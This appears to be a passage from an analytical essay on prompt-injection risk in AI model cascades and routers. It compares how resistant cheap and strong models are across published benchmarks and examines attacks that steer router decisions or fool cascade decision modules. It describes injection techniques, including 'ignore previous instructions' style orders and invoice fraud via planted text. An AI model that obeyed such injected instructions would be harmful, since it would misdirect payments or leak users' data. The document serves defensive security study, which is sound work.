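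Premise 2 is harder to assess for a router than for a web reader. A web reader always handles outside text, while a router sends such text to the cheap model only when it looks easy. A one-line complaint would probably go to a small model, but a long contract drafted by the other party's lawyers might go to a large one. The cheap model would get a larger share of outsiders' text than of the firm's own only if outsiders' text generally looked easier.

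The entry component can also change without the firm doing anything. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reports that Microsoft replaced several of the router's available models in the summer of 2026. Firms received the new set automatically unless they had chosen their own subset. Microsoft says a later version of the router added Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A firm that had tested its old models against prompt injection would have to test the new ones too. Microsoft advises customers to restrict the router to models their security team has approved, and every response names the model that produced it.

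Chat products have used routers too. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. That launch design is more than a year old, so it isn't enough to determine which model first reads an uploaded document in ChatGPT now.

### Products in which the strong model reads first

Anthropic also offers web fetching to developers, with the reverse of Claude Code's default. According to *Web fetch tool*, the service retrieves the full text of a page, and the model that requested it analyzes the text itself. If an application runs on Opus, Opus is the entry component. Anthropic warns developers about data exfiltration, the leaking of private information to an outsider, and suggests limiting the number of fetches, allowing only known safe sites or turning the tool off.

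A newer version of the tool reduces the cost without adding a cheap model to read the pages. It lets Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 write a short program that discards irrelevant parts of a page before the rest enters the conversation. An ordinary filtering program can't follow instructions hidden in the page, but it may let them through. The expensive model is still the first model to read what the program keeps.

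Browser agents often have only one model. In Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, the model that reads a page also clicks, types and fills in forms on it. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists the extension as available on all public models. If a user selects Haiku instead of the stronger Opus, a cheap model reads untrusted pages and acts on them, and no stronger model writes the final answer. Anthropic adds safety classifiers, and by default the extension reviews each action and pauses when one needs the user's approval, but Anthropic still calls the extension risky.

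The same web page can therefore go first to Haiku in Claude Code, to Opus in a developer's application, and to either in the browser extension. Which model reads it first depends on how the product works and what the user has chosen, not on how trustworthy the page is.

### What a count would have to measure

There appears to be no public count of how much untrusted text each tier of model reads, so premise 2 rests on designs like these. Some firms could check premise 1 themselves, since Microsoft, for example, lets customers of its router break down their usage by model. Checking premise 2 would also require a record of where each piece of text came from.

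Anyone counting how much text each model reads would have to decide how to treat repeated readings. Suppose Haiku reads a page of 60,000 tokens once, while Opus works in a conversation that stays at about 50,000 tokens for 23 turns. Haiku has read 55% of the total if each text counts once, but only 5% if every reading counts, because Opus has then processed 1.15 million tokens. The first count is more useful for testing the security argument because it shows how much text each model is the first to read, though the second is closer to what the models process.

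## Whether cheaper models are easier to attack

Claude Code's web reader runs on Haiku by default, while the main model is often Opus. This setup exposes the more vulnerable model to strangers' text if premise 3 is correct that the cheapest model in a system resists attack less well than the stronger ones. The premise holds for Haiku and Opus on the best current benchmark, but it fails for some other pairs. A model's developer and age predict its resistance better than its price does.

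### Cheap and strong models from the same developer

The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several AI developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the design. Contestants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. Each attack is a prompt injection meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making a payment the user didn't intend. The benchmark reuses 1,130 attacks that worked on many different models. A model's score is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, so lower is better.

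| Developer | Model | Published | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5 | October 2026 | 83.2% |
| Anthropic | Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 7.1% |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | 5.9% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 2.6% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 1.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 43.9% |
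| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 30.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% |

All of these figures come from Anthropic, and comparing July with October assumes that the benchmark stayed the same in between. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a lower-cost option and Luna as the most cost-efficient of the three, so the more expensive models in that family are more resistant to attack. The same is true of Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Attacks succeed seven times as often against Haiku as against Opus, although the difference is only six percentage points. They succeed about twice as often against Luna as against Sol, a difference of 24 points.

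Anthropic tested its rivals' models as well as its own, so the comparison calls for some caution. But the setup doesn't obviously favour Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models without its extra safeguards and tested the others through their public services, which may have had safeguards switched on.

In OpenAI's own tests, its three models came out in the opposite order. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks hidden in emails, web pages and other outside content succeeded in an average of 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest. The differences are small, but the cheapest model doesn't look weaker.

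The most likely reason is that OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find successful injections, and had also trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red's attacks. A small model may resist the kinds of attack it trained on about as well as a large one, but do worse on attacks that human contestants invented. This is a guess, but Anthropic's results for Haiku 5.5 show a similar pattern.

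### What cuts across price

Haiku 5.5 came out a year after Haiku 4.5. The attackers' success rate on the benchmark fell from 83.2% against Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% against Haiku 5.5, while the price of input fell by 90%. A test in the summer of 2026 would have correctly found Haiku 4.5 easy to attack, but that result would not have applied to Haiku 5.5.

The most capable models have also improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, a newer and more capable model than Sol, withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's internal tests, up from 96.23% for a model released two months earlier. The attackers' success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

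Resistance also varies more between developers than between tiers. Haiku 5.5, at 7.1%, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, at 20.0%, and better than every non-Claude model that Anthropic had tested in July, the best of which was Muse Spark, at 16.5%. This matters for systems that mix suppliers, as Microsoft's router can. If a firm put Haiku 5.5 in front of Sol, the cheaper model would be more resistant on this benchmark, and premise 3 would be false for that firm.

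Even within one company, a cheaper model is sometimes harder to attack. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi put the price of Opus 5 at half that of Fable 5. In a separate test of screen-based computer use, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks, and Anthropic reported success rates of 2.50% against Fable 5 and 0.18% against Opus 5. Opus 5 also did slightly better than Mythos 5, another model from the top of Anthropic's range, on the main benchmark (2.0% against 2.6%), but the difference is too small to be strong evidence with only 28 scenarios.

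In coding, the same automated attacker did slightly better against Opus 5 than against the cheaper Sonnet 5. It succeeded in about 45 of 8,000 attempts (0.56%) on Opus 5 and about 25 of 8,000 (0.31%) on Sonnet 5. Anthropic describes both as within a narrow band of low rates, which seems fair.

The kind of work makes a larger difference than any of this. On the main benchmark, attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 within 15 attempts in 0.2% of cases when it was coding, 4.0% when it was using tools, and 24.4% when it was operating a computer through its screen. The overall rate of 7.1% therefore overstates the danger to a coding assistant and badly understates it for an agent that clicks through websites.

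Yet fewer than one in 1,000 of the automated attacker's attempts succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in computer use, which Anthropic calls in line with its most advanced models. (Haiku 4.5's figures were 19% in computer use and 58% in coding.) At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be at most about 1.5%, so the number of attempts can't account for the 24.4%, and the difference must come from the attacks and scenarios. Gray Swan had trained this attacker against earlier Claude models, and what it learned from them no longer works on Haiku 5.5, while a good number of the contestants' attacks still do. Haiku 5.5 is therefore as robust as Anthropic's best models on one test but several times weaker than them on the other.

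### How Haiku 4.5 scored both 1.3% and 83.2%

Haiku 4.5 did much better in a 2026 public competition than on the benchmark. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people, competing for a share of $40,000, made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 8.5% of attempts succeeding. Among the Claude models, Haiku 4.5 had a success rate of 1.3%, Sonnet 4.5 had 1.0% and Opus 4.5 had 0.5%.

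Part of the difference between 1.3% and 83.2% is simple arithmetic. The competition figure is the share of all attempts that worked, while the benchmark figure is the chance of at least one success in 15. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

With *p* at 1.3% and *k* at 15, that comes to about 18%. Conversely, a score of 83.2% means the benchmark's attacks worked on Haiku 4.5 at least 11% of the time on average. So repeated attempts raise the rate from 1.3% to 18%, and the rest of the increase to 83.2% comes from attacks that were roughly nine times as effective.

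That isn't surprising, because the two sets of attacks were collected differently. The competition counted every message its contestants typed, including first drafts and probing messages they never submitted for judging. The benchmark contains only attacks that had already succeeded on many models. It also uses different scenarios.

The two tests probably also define success differently. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Anthropic's account of the benchmark mentions harmful actions but no concealment requirement. Among attacks that got a Claude model to take the harmful action, 41.9% also met the concealment requirement for Haiku 4.5, 37.1% for Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% for Opus 4.5. Dividing the overall attack success rates by these shares suggests that Haiku took the harmful action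 in about 3.1% of attempts and Opus in about 2.1%. These figures are approximate because nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of the two checks. By this estimate, Haiku took the harmful action about one and a half times as often as Opus, and more than half of the gap between them in the competition arose because Haiku's final answer was less likely to reveal the action.

The order of the three Claude models fits premise 3, but the comparison isn't like for like, because Haiku ran with thinking on (it wrote out reasoning before acting) while Sonnet and Opus ran with it off. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks, thinking cut the success rate against Kimi K2 from 35% to 30%. In Anthropic's coding test, thinking cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% but slightly raised it for Opus 5. If thinking helped Haiku 4.5 resist attacks, the competition understated how much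 more vulnerable it was than the other two models.

Opus 4.5 shows the same discrepancy as Haiku, so it isn't specific to small models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 99% for a hundred attempts. The real figure is much lower because attempts aren't independent: attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others, however often the attacker tries. In the competition, contestants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. A model with a low average failure rate can therefore still fail nearly every time on a few tasks, and a patient attacker needs to find only one of them.

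### Injections that people have really published

Injections on the open web are cruder than the attacks contestants write to win prizes. They are often little more than an order to ignore previous instructions and return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of these injections, each from a different web page, and asked 13 models to summarize the pages. They presented every page in four formats and checked all 5,200 runs by hand.

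| Models | Runs | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer | Mentioned the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed-source (size unknown) | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

This is the closest published experiment to the work of a web reader. Small models did worst by a clear margin, and excluding failed runs would raise the attack success rate to 5.0% for small models but only to 1.3% for large ones. There is no trend above the smallest size. The counts are low, with 14 successful attacks against the large models and 12 against the medium ones. The small group contains only three models, so one bad model could account for much of its rate.

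The format of the page mattered about as much as the size of the model. When Khodayari and colleagues reduced pages to plain text, small models followed 8.0% of the injections and the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. With the original HTML (the code that tells a browser how to display the page), the rate across all models was 1.1%. They attribute the difference to the HTML showing which text is hidden from human visitors, a clue that plain text removes. Claude Code converts pages to simply formatted text, which saves tokens but may also remove some of the evidence that would help the model reading them recognize an injection.

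### Tests in which larger models did worse

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long computing jobs, such as debugging a program or deploying a system, in sealed environments where the agent could run one command per turn. The researchers planted 56 different attacks in places an agent would come across during the job, including files, settings and the output of other programs. They used a judge model to classify, from the record of each run, whether the attack had influenced the agent's actions. Across 26,220 runs without defences, the average attack success rate was 19.6%.

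| Family | Smaller or cheaper model | Larger or dearer model | More resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Nano, 8.4% | GPT-5, 26.3% | smaller |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite, 17.6% | Flash, 23.2% | smaller |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion parameters, 20.9% | 32 billion, 25.7% | smaller |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion, 18.7% | 27 billion, 13.8% | larger |
| Llama 3 | 3 billion, 29.9% | 8 billion, 22.0% | larger |
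| Claude | Haiku 4.5, 8.4% | Sonnet 4.6, 3.2% | unclear |

The GPT-5 result is the most striking and one of the most solid. Both models went through 1,599 attacked runs. A second scoring method, in which a program checked for physical traces such as altered credentials, gave an even wider gap, at 25.8% for GPT-5 and 5.6% for Nano. Nguyen and colleagues concluded from the records that GPT-5 often mistook an injected instruction for a legitimate step in the job and carried it out. It also finished the user's own task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the result could easily have missed the attack.

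The Claude row doesn't support premise 3. Nguyen and colleagues warn that Sonnet 4.6 kept hitting a spending limit, which ended many of its runs early, so its 3.2% shouldn't count as robustness. The trace-based scores reverse the order, with Sonnet at 11.4% and Haiku at 8.6%.

These results also depend on the software around the model. All the figures in the table come from one simple agent program. The researchers replayed some of the successful attacks on the same models inside two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and only 102 of 456 worked again. Some of that drop would probably have happened even without changing the software, because injections are unreliable. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, up to half failed even on the more robust models. But the order of the models also changed, which suggests that a ranking from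 one agent program may not hold in another.

INFUSE shows that a larger model isn't always safer than a smaller one from the same family. But it doesn't overturn the more recent benchmark results for GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5, because most of the models it tested are at least a year old, and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 12.6%, less than half GPT-5's rate.

### Obedience, ability and training

An attack on an agent works only if the agent reaches the planted text, treats it as an instruction and carries it out. A weak model can fail at the first or last step and so look resistant. Khodayari and colleagues saw this happen with long inputs. Models given a page's full technical record followed only 0.2% of the injections, but a quarter of the runs failed because the input was too long for some models. Nguyen and colleagues also found that models whose agents took more steps on unattacked jobs tended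 to have higher attack rates (a correlation of about 0.50), possibly because an agent that does more work comes across more planted text. However, the link disappeared when the researchers compared runs by the same model.

GPT-5-Nano's lower attack rate may come partly from incompetence, since it completed 65.0% of the jobs when nobody was attacking it, against 92.5% for GPT-5. Dividing each attack rate by the model's completion rate, a crude correction, gives 12.9% for Nano and 28.4% for GPT-5, so most of the gap remains. A less capable model is not necessarily safer. The smallest Llama model completed only 17.5% of its jobs but acted on 29.9% of the injections. A weak model can still carry out an attack because installing a backdoor can take one command, while fixing the user's software may take fifty.

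The better explanation for GPT-5 is that people pay for models that follow instructions well. A model that notices a line in a file about a required setup step and carefully completes it is more useful on legitimate projects, but also more dangerous when an attacker has planted the line. Greater skill can therefore make a model easier to exploit unless its developer also trains it to check who wrote the instructions.

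A page reader needs much less skill to do harm. It receives the whole page every time, so it always reaches the planted text, and any model on sale can leave the complaints out of a summary. The attack's success therefore depends only on the middle step, whether the model treats the text as an instruction. INFUSE is weak evidence that a small model would be safe in this job, since some of the protection it found may have come from the other two steps. The summarizing experiment, in which small models did worst, deserves more weight here, though nobody seems to have repeated it with Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The Gray Swan benchmark measures harmful actions, which a reader with no tools can't take.

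Security training probably accounts for the largest changes. The fall from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 happened within the cheapest tier, so a bigger price tag can't have caused it. TechRepublic gives another example from OpenAI. One attack imitates the model's own private reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. It worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI had trained the newer model on attacks from GPT-Red. (Sol may also be a more capable model in general, so training against attacks needn't deserve all the credit.)

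Dziemian and colleagues reached a similar view by comparing developers. Across their 13 models, scores on a graduate-level science test correlated only weakly with attack success (−0.31), and the correlation could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. However, the wrong kind of training doesn't help much. Meta had trained one of the 13, the 70-billion-parameter SecAlign, specifically to resist prompt injection, but it belonged to the open-weight group, which was generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

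Prompt wording can matter as much as the choice of model. INFUSE added explicit warnings against injected instructions to the prompts of five small or cheap models, on tasks where attacks had worked especially well. The average success rate of the attacks dropped from 58.2% to 14.3%, and for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model it dropped to 1.4%. The attackers could not adapt to the warnings, so the real benefit is likely smaller. The warnings also reduced one model's ability to do its job by 17 points. Still, the web-reading prompt that Shilkov found in Claude Code in 2025 had no such warning.

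### Small models as judges

A judge must first recognise an injection. Khodayari and colleagues recorded how often the summarizing models mentioned, without being asked, that a page contained one. Small models did so in 4.8% of runs and closed-source models in 25.1%. If these rates indicate how well models would detect attacks when asked to look for them, small models would make poor judges. But a model that notices an injection may not resist it. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, for instance by warning the user about the page while answering in German as the page had demanded.

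Specialised judges can also miss many attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two ready-made safety classifiers, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, on the same high-risk tasks where the written warnings had worked so well. The attack success rate fell only from 58.2% to about 44%. Developers had built them to catch harmful conversations, and an instruction to change a line in a settings file doesn't look like a harmful conversation.

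Classifiers built to detect injections do better. Anthropic's injection probes inspect what a tool returns before the main model acts on it. In the coding test, they reduced the attack success rate from 7.03% to 2.09% against Opus 4.8 and from 0.56% to 0.18% against Opus 5. They made almost no difference with Mythos 5. At rates this low, few successful attacks are left to catch, and these may be ones that the probes also classify as harmless.

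The most encouraging result for cheap judges was a by-product of INFUSE, which tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a small and rather old model, could be trusted to decide which runs an attacker had compromised. INFUSE compared the model's verdicts with those of people who hadn't seen them, using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for no better than chance and 1 for perfect. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.53 and tended to miss compromises. A committee of three cheap models from different developers (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored 0.92.

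GPT-4o-mini was one of the worst agents in the study, falling for 33.8% of attacks. It was a mediocre judge by itself but a useful member of a committee. Judging was easier in the study than it would be in a live system, for two reasons. The judge read the whole record afterward, including what the agent had done, while a judge that screens incoming pages has to decide before anything happens. The attackers had also aimed their text at the agent. Someone who knew that a small model would be checking the page could add a few lines addressed to the checker, and a committee might hold up less well if the same lines worked on all its members. The committee's high score makes it worth testing against such attacks, but isn't yet enough reason to rely on it.

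### The limits of fixed attack sets

Most of the comparisons above replay existing attacks. This keeps them fair, because every model faces the same text, but models can improve on the test without becoming equally resistant to new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating AI company the attacks that had worked on its own models, to help it build defences, so later scores on similar attacks partly depend on which companies have studied them.

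A test that a model passes every time also can't show whether the next model is better, or whether a cheaper one would have been good enough. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software.

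Tests with human attackers may also be the wrong measure. OpenAI ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the competition, using scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't seen in training. It found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. A cheap model and a strong one that look equally safe against people could differ greatly against software like this, or both could fail. After 6,000 attempts on one system had failed, Willison (2026) thought that developers' training did seem to make injection much harder. He still wouldn't deploy a model where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

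Unlike a seller who hides text on a product page, contestants in the competition could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound for an attack that gets a single turn. But a seller can practise on the same model beforehand if the AI product's documentation names it.

Attacks that beat strong models generally work on weak ones too, but attacks that beat weak models work on strong ones much less often. Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, and the success rate on every other model was between 44% and 81%. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest targets, worked on Opus 4.5. Attackers should therefore prepare for the strongest model unless they know a weak one will read the page, in which case they can use a simpler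 attack.

Attackers can also practice for less money on a cheaper model. Benchmarks compare models at an equal number of attempts, but at list prices, an attacker with a fixed budget can make forty times as many attempts on Haiku 5.5 as on Opus 5.5.

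## What an attacker gains from a cascade

At current prices, a cascade cuts the firm's monthly bill for reading 10,000 invoices from $100 to $15, but it may also make the firm easier to defraud. The added risk depends on more than the two models' average resistance to attack, because whoever writes an invoice may be able to influence which model's answer the firm uses.

### The price of stopping early

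*When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) works out how much more often a cascade fails than its strongest model would on its own. A failure can be a wrong answer or an injection that works.

For two models the derivation is short. An input stops early when the decision module accepts the cheap model's answer. Let *s* be the share of inputs that stop early, *c* the cheap model's failure rate on them, and *d* the rate at which the strong model would have failed on those same inputs. The rest escalate, and the strong model fails on a share *r* of them. The overall failure rates are:

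*cascade: sc + (1 − s)r*

*strong model alone: sd + (1 − s)r*

The strong model reads the escalated inputs in both designs, so the second terms cancel. The difference is:

*s(c − d)*

A longer cascade has one such term for every model before the last. The formula assumes that the strong model starts again from the original input. If it edits the cheap model's draft instead, a corrupted draft could raise *r*, and the cascade would do worse than the formula predicts.

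Suppose that 80% of hostile inputs stop at the cheap model and the rest escalate to the strong one. Suppose also that the cheap model fails on 10% of hostile inputs and the strong model on 2%, whether or not the inputs escalate. The cascade then fails on 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4% of hostile inputs, compared with 2% for the strong model alone. If the attacker can make every input stop at the cheap model, the cascade fails on 10%. An attacker who could steer each input separately might do slightly better, by stopping the inputs that fool the cheap model and escalating those that fool only the strong one. If no input fools both models, the cascade then fails on 12%, which is worse than either model alone.

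The result reverses if the cheap model is more robust than the strong model on the inputs it keeps. With *c* at 1% instead of 10%, the cascade fails on 1.2% of inputs and is safer than the strong model. Sun and colleagues call their condition "mild" because later models are usually better, but the condition concerns only the inputs that stop early, and a good decision module keeps exactly those on which the cheap model does well.

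The reversal happens on ordinary data. In *Signed Rescue Routing*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two open models from the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions. The larger model corrected the smaller one on 12.4% of the questions but replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 5.3%. A cascade that tried to predict both events and escalated half the questions got 69.4% right, against 68.9% for the larger model alone. That half-point difference is weak evidence, because the paper's figures for corrections per escalated question add up to more corrections than the test contained. The reversal could also happen under attack, since GPT-5-Nano acted on far fewer planted instructions than GPT-5 in the INFUSE tests.

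Claude Code's default web reader is nearly the opposite of a cautious cascade. The main model rarely reads a page directly, so *s* is close to 1 and the system is exposed to almost the full difference between *c* and *d*.

### When the decision module fails

Sun and colleagues tested their argument by adding hostile text to questions with known answers. In one of their cascades, GPT-2 answers first, a small BERT classifier decides whether to accept the answer, and the much larger Phi-3-medium answers the escalated questions. The attacker in this test knew both the cheap model and the decision module.

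| | Ordinary questions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade right | 78% | 21% |
| Strong model alone right | 76% | 63% |
| Cheap model alone right | 48% | 16% |
| Decision module right | 86.5% | 18% |
| Questions that stop early (estimate) | 61% | 66% |
| Cheap model wrong on those (estimate) | 22% | nearly 100% |
| Strong model wrong on the same ones (estimate) | 25% | 36% |

The estimates follow from the published accuracies and token costs, and they show where the damage came from. On ordinary questions, *s(c − d)* is about −2 points, so the cascade outperforms its strongest model and the "mild" condition does not hold. Under attack, *s(c − d)* is about +42 points.

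An attacker can increase the difference by making more inputs stop early or by making the cheap model do worse on the ones that stop. Here the share that stopped early hardly changed, but the module now accepted wrong answers and escalated nearly all the right ones. If the module had stayed as accurate as before, the cascade would have got roughly 60% of the questions right, even with GPT-2's accuracy down to 16%. Most of the harm therefore came from fooling the module, which was supposed to catch the cheap model's mistakes.

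Sun and colleagues sensibly recommend watching for abnormal escalation patterns. But the escalation rate in this test fell from about 39% to 34%, which might not have set off an alarm in a monitor that tracked only that rate.

The same comparison can be made for ten more two-model cascades. On ordinary questions, nine of the eleven cascades were less accurate than their strong model, by up to six points. Under attack, all eleven were less accurate, by 5.5 to 42 points. Sun and colleagues attacked nine of the eleven with text they had prepared against a different cascade, so the attacker didn't need to know the target's components. Three of those nine used models that customers can reach only through a developer's paid service. The accuracy of these three cascades fell from 91–94% to about 75%, while their strong models stayed between 87% and 89%.

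These gaps probably overstate the danger to a current system. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and no firm would use it to read invoices now. The comparison also favours the strong model, because Sun and colleagues aimed the text at the cheap model and the decision module. An attacker who faced only the strong model would target that instead, though attacks that work on strong models are harder to find. The tests counted wrong answers, not stolen data or misdirected payments. The formula covers those too, but with different numbers.

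### Why ordinary confidence says little about hostile input

An operator usually sets the escalation threshold using ordinary data. Suppose the firm tested Haiku on a set of invoices, and 99% of the answers that scored above 0.9 for confidence were right. If a fraudster tries fifty wordings and sends the one that produces a confident wrong answer, that 99% figure doesn't apply to the invoice he sends.

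Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Deferral*, measured how badly such a threshold can fail. Their cascades answered questions about images, using small and large models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL families. They set each threshold on clean images so that a chosen share of questions, such as 10% or 30%, would escalate, and then kept it fixed. On hostile images, close to 100% of questions escalated in most settings. In one test, the small Gemma model's average probability for its chosen answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04.

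The attacker in this study needed access to the cheap model or a closely related model, but did not know which confidence score the cascade used or where the threshold was. Two other scores, one based on the whole response and one on agreement between repeated answers, also fell. Compressing the images, adding random noise or reducing the number of colours did not restore normal behaviour.

However, the answers improved. With a threshold meant to escalate 10% of questions, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 74% to 90% because the strong model answered nearly everything. The victim is the company that pays for the strong model. A fraudster instead wants a confident wrong answer, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a hostile image could produce one.

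*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that attacks can severely distort the confidence that models state in words, and that most countermeasures did nothing or made things worse. An attacker may not need to tamper with the confidence score. If an invoice plainly gives the thief's account number, a model that copies it correctly should report high confidence, and checking the answer against the source will confirm it.

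Test results can also fail to carry over to new tasks when no attacker is adapting to them. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied operators who use test results to pick the safest model, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections. They compared the harm under that model with the harm under the best choice in hindsight. The extra harm was seven to nine times as large when the new tasks came from groups the operator hadn't tested. Fraudulent invoices are likely to differ from a firm's test data at least as much.

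### Pushing queries up and pushing them down

Researchers have studied routers more than cascades, and have mostly assumed an attacker who wants to reach the expensive model. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) tested the four routers from the RouteLLM project, each set to send about half its queries to the strong model. When they knew how the router worked, adding the same short text to every query sent between 73% and 100% of the queries meant for the cheap model to the strong one. Text prepared against one router also redirected about 70% of such queries when used on the others.

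When Shafran and colleagues reused text in this way, an average of only 1.2% of queries moved down to the cheap model. Those downgrades were accidental, because the attack was meant to push queries up, so the figure doesn't show how hard deliberate downgrading is. In an appendix, they tried to push queries down. On three of the routers, they moved between 9% and 80% of the queries meant for the strong model, and on the fourth, between 1% and 5%.

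*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) repeated both kinds of attack on the same routers, partly with the same method. The table shows its results for grade-school maths questions when the attacker could see the router's scores.

| Router | Shafran and colleagues, up | Shafran and colleagues, down | Zhang and colleagues, up | Zhang and colleagues, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to past queries | 98% | 48% | 90% | 71% |
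| Matrix factorization | 100% | 78% | 99% | 95% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 80% | 99% | 74% |
| Language model (8 billion parameters) | 94% | 4% | 86% | 10% |

Upgrades worked better than downgrades in every row, but only the language-model router came close to resisting downgrades. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strange added text makes a query look more complicated, which makes it easier for an attacker to reach the strong model and harder to force the use of the cheap one. Some attempts to downgrade queries on the language-model router sent more of them to the strong model instead. In one test, the cheap model's share fell from 50% to 32.5%.

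Maths questions were the easiest to downgrade. The attack cut the share of correct answers from 38% to 15% on the matrix-factorization router. Zhang and colleagues suspect that difficult queries in general are more susceptible. If so, attackers could most easily divert the queries that most need the strong model.

A cruder method is to write an instruction to the router. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that a user could tell it to ignore its rules. Shafran and colleagues tried asking for the strong model in four different wordings, which usually worked poorly. On the maths questions, every wording led the matrix-factorization router to send the cheap model all the queries meant for the strong one. Many routers score a request as text instead of following it. A language model acting as the router might be more likely to follow it.

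Shafran and colleagues tested commercial routers around the end of 2024 and found that their resistance to the attack varied widely. On Unify, the added text sent 79–91% of the queries meant for the cheap model to the expensive one and multiplied the cost by 1.7. NotDiamond was more robust, with 15–21% of such queries redirected in its main test. On OpenRouter, nine of the forty pieces of text sent every query to GPT-4o, which multiplied the cost by more than eight, and the others had no effect. These services have probably changed since then.

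Much of the evidence on manipulated routing therefore concerns higher bills, not worse judgement. An upgrade usually hurts the seller with hidden text on a product page, because the stronger model is harder to fool. The deliberate downgrades and the accuracy attack by Sun and colleagues matter most to the security argument. Bhatti and Vaddina also consider an attacker who can force a given share of requests onto the cheap model, but they assume this ability rather than demonstrate it.

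The attackers in these studies also had more control than a web page's author does. They either wrote the query or intercepted it on the way to the router. Shafran and colleagues leave attacks through third-party content to future work. Such attacks could be possible wherever the router reads an agent's whole conversation before each step, as Microsoft's does, because the router would then read any page the agent had opened in the previous step.

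A router that chooses only once, at the start, can't be influenced by the page, but it also can't respond to it. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that on AgentDojo, even a perfect router that had to choose before the injection arrived would reduce harm by at most two percentage points compared with the best single model. This is partly because the best models already allowed little harm on that benchmark.

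### What filtering costs

One defence is to filter out hostile text before it reaches the router or the cheap model. Sun and colleagues tried three simple filters on a cascade that classifies news headlines. The attack had cut the cascade's accuracy from 78% to 23%, and the filters raised it to between 41.5% and 50%. Stricter settings caught more attacks but did more damage to ordinary headlines. The strictest setting of one filter stopped 79% of the attacks but interfered with 45.5% of ordinary headlines. Another interfered with 6.5% but stopped only about a quarter of the attacks.

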